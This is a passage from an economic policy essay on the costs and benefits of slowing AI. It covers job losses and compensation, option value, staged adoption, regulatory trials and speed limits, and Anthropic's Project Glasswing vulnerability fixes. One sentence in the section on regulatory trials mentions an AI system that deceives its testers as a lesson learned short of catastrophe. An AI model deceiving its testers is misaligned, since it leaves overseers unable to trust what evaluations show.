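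### Weighing jobs against a year of delay

Suppose 20% of workers lose their jobs to AI and each loses two years' earnings, about the middle of Davis and von Wachter's range. Averaged over all workers, the loss is 0.4 years' earnings. US wages are roughly $40,000 per person in the country, the same as Jones's figure for average consumption, so the loss is also about 0.4 consumption-years per person.

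On more pessimistic assumptions, these workers can't borrow, so each loses the equivalent of 4 consumption-years in the first four years, and early deaths add another 5 to each worker's loss. The average loss over everyone is then 1.8 consumption-years. The table shows how much of the loss a one-year delay would have to prevent to be worthwhile, with a curvature of 2.

| What AI brings | Cost of a year's delay | If the transition costs 0.4 | If it costs 1.8 |
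|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth and half as many deaths | 3.0 | Impossible (750%) | Impossible (170%) |
| 10% growth only | 0.67 | Impossible (170%) | 37% |
| 2.5% growth only | 0.11 | 28% | 6% |

In the first row, a year's delay costs more than the whole transition, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it saved every job.

How much a year of delay would reduce workers' losses depends on how people use it. Stretching the takeover in the first example from five years to ten reduces layoffs from 875 to 750. If the slower pace also keeps unemployment low, so that each person laid off loses 1.4 years' earnings instead of 2.8, the total loss falls by 57%. The benefits of AI would arrive 2.5 years later on average, so each year of delay prevents about 23% of the loss. If early deaths fall in the same proportion, that is worth 0.09 consumption-years on the lower estimate and 0.41 on the higher one.

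Savings of that size would make little difference to the main comparison, lowering the baseline break-even risk reduction from 0.65 percentage points to 0.63 or 0.56. They could justify a slowdown by themselves only if AI brought little growth and no medical progress, which isn't impossible. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for machines that replace workers without making production much cheaper, such as a phone system that frustrates callers but costs slightly less than a receptionist. The case for slowing AI to protect workers is much stronger for AI of that kind than for AI that could cure diseases.

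The calculation also assumes that people eventually find other work. Amodei thinks there is a decent possibility of large and lasting job losses, because AI copies human thinking so broadly. If 20% of workers could never earn again, a year's delay would let them keep one more year's pay, worth an average of 0.2 years' earnings across all workers. But each further year of delay would only postpone the same loss, and younger workers would eventually face it too. Workers who could never earn again would need a permanent income from another source.

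### Paying workers instead

An alternative to delaying AI is to compensate the people who lose out. Giving two years' pay to 20% of American workers would cost about $5.4 trillion. If economic growth rose to 10%, the extra output from the first two years of faster growth would more than cover this. If growth rose only to 2.5%, it would take about eight years of extra output.

In theory, compensation is also the better policy. Lehr and Restrepo find that if the government could pay exactly the workers whom machines had harmed, it would have no reason to tax automation. In practice, it is hard to tell who lost a job to a machine. For every dollar of income that American workers lost to Chinese competition, payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers harmed by imports, rose by less than a cent. Government payments of all kinds rose by about ten cents.

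Adequate programmes would also have to be far larger than existing ones. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to give each affected worker about $19,000 to help them as much as the paper's automation tax would. The total would be about $1.1 trillion, compared with the $551 million Congress budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. But most of that money would be a transfer from some people to others. The cost to society as a whole is the harm done by the taxes that fund it, which is probably much smaller.

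Broader payments avoid the need to identify which workers automation has harmed. In the model in Atolia, Holland and Kreamer's *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, a majority of workers would choose to tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and use the money for a partial basic income. Lehr and Restrepo are less keen on general programmes because, when automation harms only a small group, most of the money goes to people who don't need it. This objection would be much weaker if AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs.

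Amodei proposes retraining grants, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which would replace part of the income people lose when they have to take lower-paid jobs. If the job losses are permanent, he would add a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. These programmes could still arrive too late. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he observes that AI could go from an amusing toy to outperforming experts in that time. Workers who can't borrow need help in the first months, because they could lose their homes if it takes years to arrive.

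But a tax on automation or a compulsory slowdown also needs a law. So the fear that help for workers will come too late is a reason to prepare that help now, and a reason to delay AI only where developers or regulators can slow it without waiting for a legislature. Levy Yeyati finds that retraining programmes work far better if governments build them before job losses peak, and that better programmes raise the optimal speed of automation.

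National compensation also works poorly when jobs are lost in one country and the profits are made in another. If an American company's AI takes over the work of a call centre in Manila, most of the profits will be made and taxed in the United States, and the Philippine government will lose some of its tax revenue from wages. An American basic income wouldn't cover the Manila workers, but a slower transition would give them more time.

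## Time to learn and to adapt institutions

A slower transition would also give people time to find out what harm AI does before they rely on it, and to prepare rules and defences. The value of that time depends on whether people could undo a mistake and on what they would learn by waiting.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is what people gain by postponing a decision until they know more. Suppose a country could put AI tutors in all its schools this year. If the tutors work well, each year of use is worth 1. If they stop children from learning to think for themselves, each year of use is a net loss of 2, and schools that have come to rely on them can't give them up. The country cares equally about each of the next 20 years. By waiting one year, it would learn whether the tutors are harmful.

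If the chance of harm is p, adopting the tutors now is worth

20 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 20 − 60p

Waiting loses a year of benefits but avoids the mistake, so it is worth

19 × (1 − p) = 19 − 19p

Waiting is better than adopting now if p, the chance of harm, is above 1/41, or 2.4%. At a 10% chance of harm, adopting now is worth 14 and waiting is worth 17.1. Adopting now is better than never adopting as long as p is below 33%, so between 2.4% and 33% the country should postpone the tutors even though adopting them now would be worthwhile.

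The threshold is low because waiting loses one year of benefits, while a mistake lasts for 20 years. It rises when people learn less from a year of waiting. If waiting had only a 50% chance of revealing the harm, the threshold would be 4.5%, and with a 10% chance it would be about 15%. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the idea to companies adopting AI, warns that waiting has option value only if the later decision is really open.

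Waiting is also less useful if schools can reverse their decision. If they could drop harmful tutors after a year, adopting now would be worth 20 − 22p, and waiting would be better only if p were above 33%. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a social change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Human extinction would meet that standard, but few uses of AI in schools would.

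The same reasoning applies to a launch that might kill everyone. In the worked example with a 10% risk, if a warning would stop the launch for good, a year of testing is worth the delay even if it has only about a 7% chance of exposing the danger when the AI is deadly.

### Why faster growth can call for slower use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. If it does, half of the industries using it can't switch back. The yearly damage in an industry is between one and five times what the technology produces there, so the damage grows as the technology improves.

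Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The chance falls from 20% to 13% after ten years and to 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later, with the safest industries adopting the technology first and the most dangerous ones last.

The table uses their formula to compare a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year with one that improves by 3.8%. In both cases, the old technology improves by 2% a year.

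| | New technology improves by 2.6% | New technology improves by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First industry should adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Last industry should adopt | Year 43 | Year 59 |

A faster-growing technology overtakes the old one sooner, so the safest industries should adopt it earlier. But in the most dangerous industries, faster growth also makes a mistake much worse. After 40 years, the extra output from switching is 21% of what the new technology produces at the lower growth rate and 51% at the higher one, a share 2.4 times as large. At a 4% discount rate, lasting damage that starts at 1 a year adds up to 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and to 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The possible loss is seven times as large, a bigger increase than the gain, so these industries need more years without a disaster before adopting the technology is worthwhile.

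Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If the damage would be less than what the technology produces, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

The dates themselves deserve little weight. The total damage is so large at 3.8% because that rate is so close to the discount rate, and the model breaks down if growth exceeds 4%, so it can't describe an economy growing at 10%. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nothing is lost by waiting at first. If the new technology were 50% better from the start and improved by 2.6% a year, about an eighth of industries should adopt it immediately and the last after 29 years instead of 43.

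Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that governments can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a while. This supports restricting how people use AI but not pausing its development, because the technology in the model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it.

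### Harms that people discover only by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it would work for harms such as misinformation or disruption in schools, which depend on how people react. If only use reveals a harm, a country that waits a year will be just as uncertain about it afterward. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that the case for a pause rests on learning about harms during it.

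Gans finds that people should adopt AI quickly when they can learn about it only by using it and can reverse their decision. In the school example, trying the tutors would be worthwhile even if the chance of harm were as high as 91%, because failure would mean one bad year and success 20 good ones.

If schools can't stop using a technology once they adopt it, it may be best to start with only some of them. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of people using the technology. On that assumption, and with a 10% chance of harm, the best share of schools to start with is 59%. If a trial in 10% of schools were enough to reveal any harm, the best share would be 10%.

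| What people can learn | Can schools go back? | Schools that should start now | Value over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, by waiting or by use | No | All | 14.0 |
| More, the more schools use the tutors | No | 59% | 14.6 |
| Everything, from a trial in 10% of schools | No | 10% | 16.8 |
| Everything, by waiting a year | No | None | 17.1 |
| Everything, from a year of use | Yes | All | 17.8 |

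In this example, being able to reverse adoption is worth more than a delay that resolves all uncertainty. In a commentary, Gans (2024) recommends institutional reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. For instance, a school that still set some exams without AI could more easily drop a harmful AI tutor.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes trials for new AI systems whose risks are very uncertain. The regulator first limits a system to a small number of users, then uses the results to approve a wide release or order its withdrawal. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials, known as *regulatory sandboxes*, since Britain introduced them in 2015.

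Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxing the harm, the remedy economists would normally suggest, fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. A developer who is sure that a system is harmless expects to pay almost no tax on future damage, so the tax doesn't encourage caution. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more in advance, but then they would all pretend to be worried. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

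Trials work less well for the worst risks. If the regulator can't reverse a release, a trial has no value in their model, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the system based on what people already know. A small trial may also miss harms that take years to appear. Nobody could learn from human extinction, so the lessons would have to come from less serious failures, such as a system that deceives its testers.

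### Raising the limit as evidence arrives

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can learn about both by using it and by waiting. Each year, a company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale it back. A regulator sets a maximum scale for each year and revises it as evidence comes in. The maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself.

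They prove that no other policy, including any tax, guarantees society a better result in the worst case than this limit. In the worst case, the company knows no more than the regulator, so the regulator can't improve on its own choice. If the company knows more, it may decide to stay below the limit. Since it is more eager than society to scale up, it must have a good reason for holding back, and its caution benefits society as well. They also prove that, of all the policies with the same worst-case guarantee, the limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

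The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and a larger scale makes a good one better and a bad one worse. A technology that is useful up to a point and dangerous beyond it doesn't fit.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks.
- The regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and can enforce the limit.
- There is only one company, so the model leaves out competition between companies or countries.

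The theorem doesn't determine how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that open, along with who should decide and how to enforce it. In the school example, the right limit for the first year could be none of the schools, 10%, 59% or all of them, even though in each case the chance of harm is 10% and schools can never go back. People could therefore accept the theorem and still disagree completely about how fast AI should advance. The theorem also doesn't support any particular number in the proposals for waiting periods and caps on computing power.

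### How software developers used extra time

Waiting can also give people time to make a technology less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if society can gradually reduce the harm, as long as reducing it doesn't get easier at a larger scale.

Software security is a recent test of whether people use such time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws, but didn't release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the aim was to let defenders fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

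Some of them used the time to fix flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier. Businesses using a weaker, publicly available model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to these projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. That is roughly 90 fixes a month since April. At that pace, the remaining reports would take about four years to clear, though some won't need a fix.

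The main shortage seems to be people, since a serious flaw takes only two weeks to fix on average. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes projects flooded with reports from people using chatbots, whose maintainers have to work out which flaws matter and whether the proposed fixes are safe.

Outside critics give an even lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, among 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of those findings to anyone who could fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. But 12% is still low after seven months. Schneier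 also complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

Maintainers may also have less time to act once a flaw becomes public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects need to release fixes faster. More money and staff for open-source projects would therefore make each month of delay more useful.

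### Whether institutions would waste a delay

Sceptics can argue that governments and companies adapt only under pressure, which a delay would just postpone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. It also warns that rulemaking procedures can become so burdensome that agencies stop updating their rules. If institutions work this way, delaying AI by a year might only delay the same rushed response by a year.

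The 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months proposed that AI laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols. No general pause followed, so nobody knows whether they would have done it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call now looks premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from also suggests that the call was premature.

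Project Glasswing partly supports the sceptics. Mozilla fixed those 271 flaws because a model existed that could find them, and a year's delay in building the model wouldn't have shown Mozilla where to look. But Mozilla only had to see what the model could do, not suffer a disaster first. For dangers that come from public misuse, this favours building a system and then holding back its release while defenders prepare. Holding back release helps less if the system could cause a catastrophe inside the laboratory.

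If institutions might waste a delay, it must reduce risk by more when they do use it. In the baseline, a one-year delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by an average of 0.65 percentage points to break even. If there is a 50% chance that institutions would use the year, it must cut the risk by 1.3 points when they do. If that chance is only 10%, it must cut the risk by 6.5 points.
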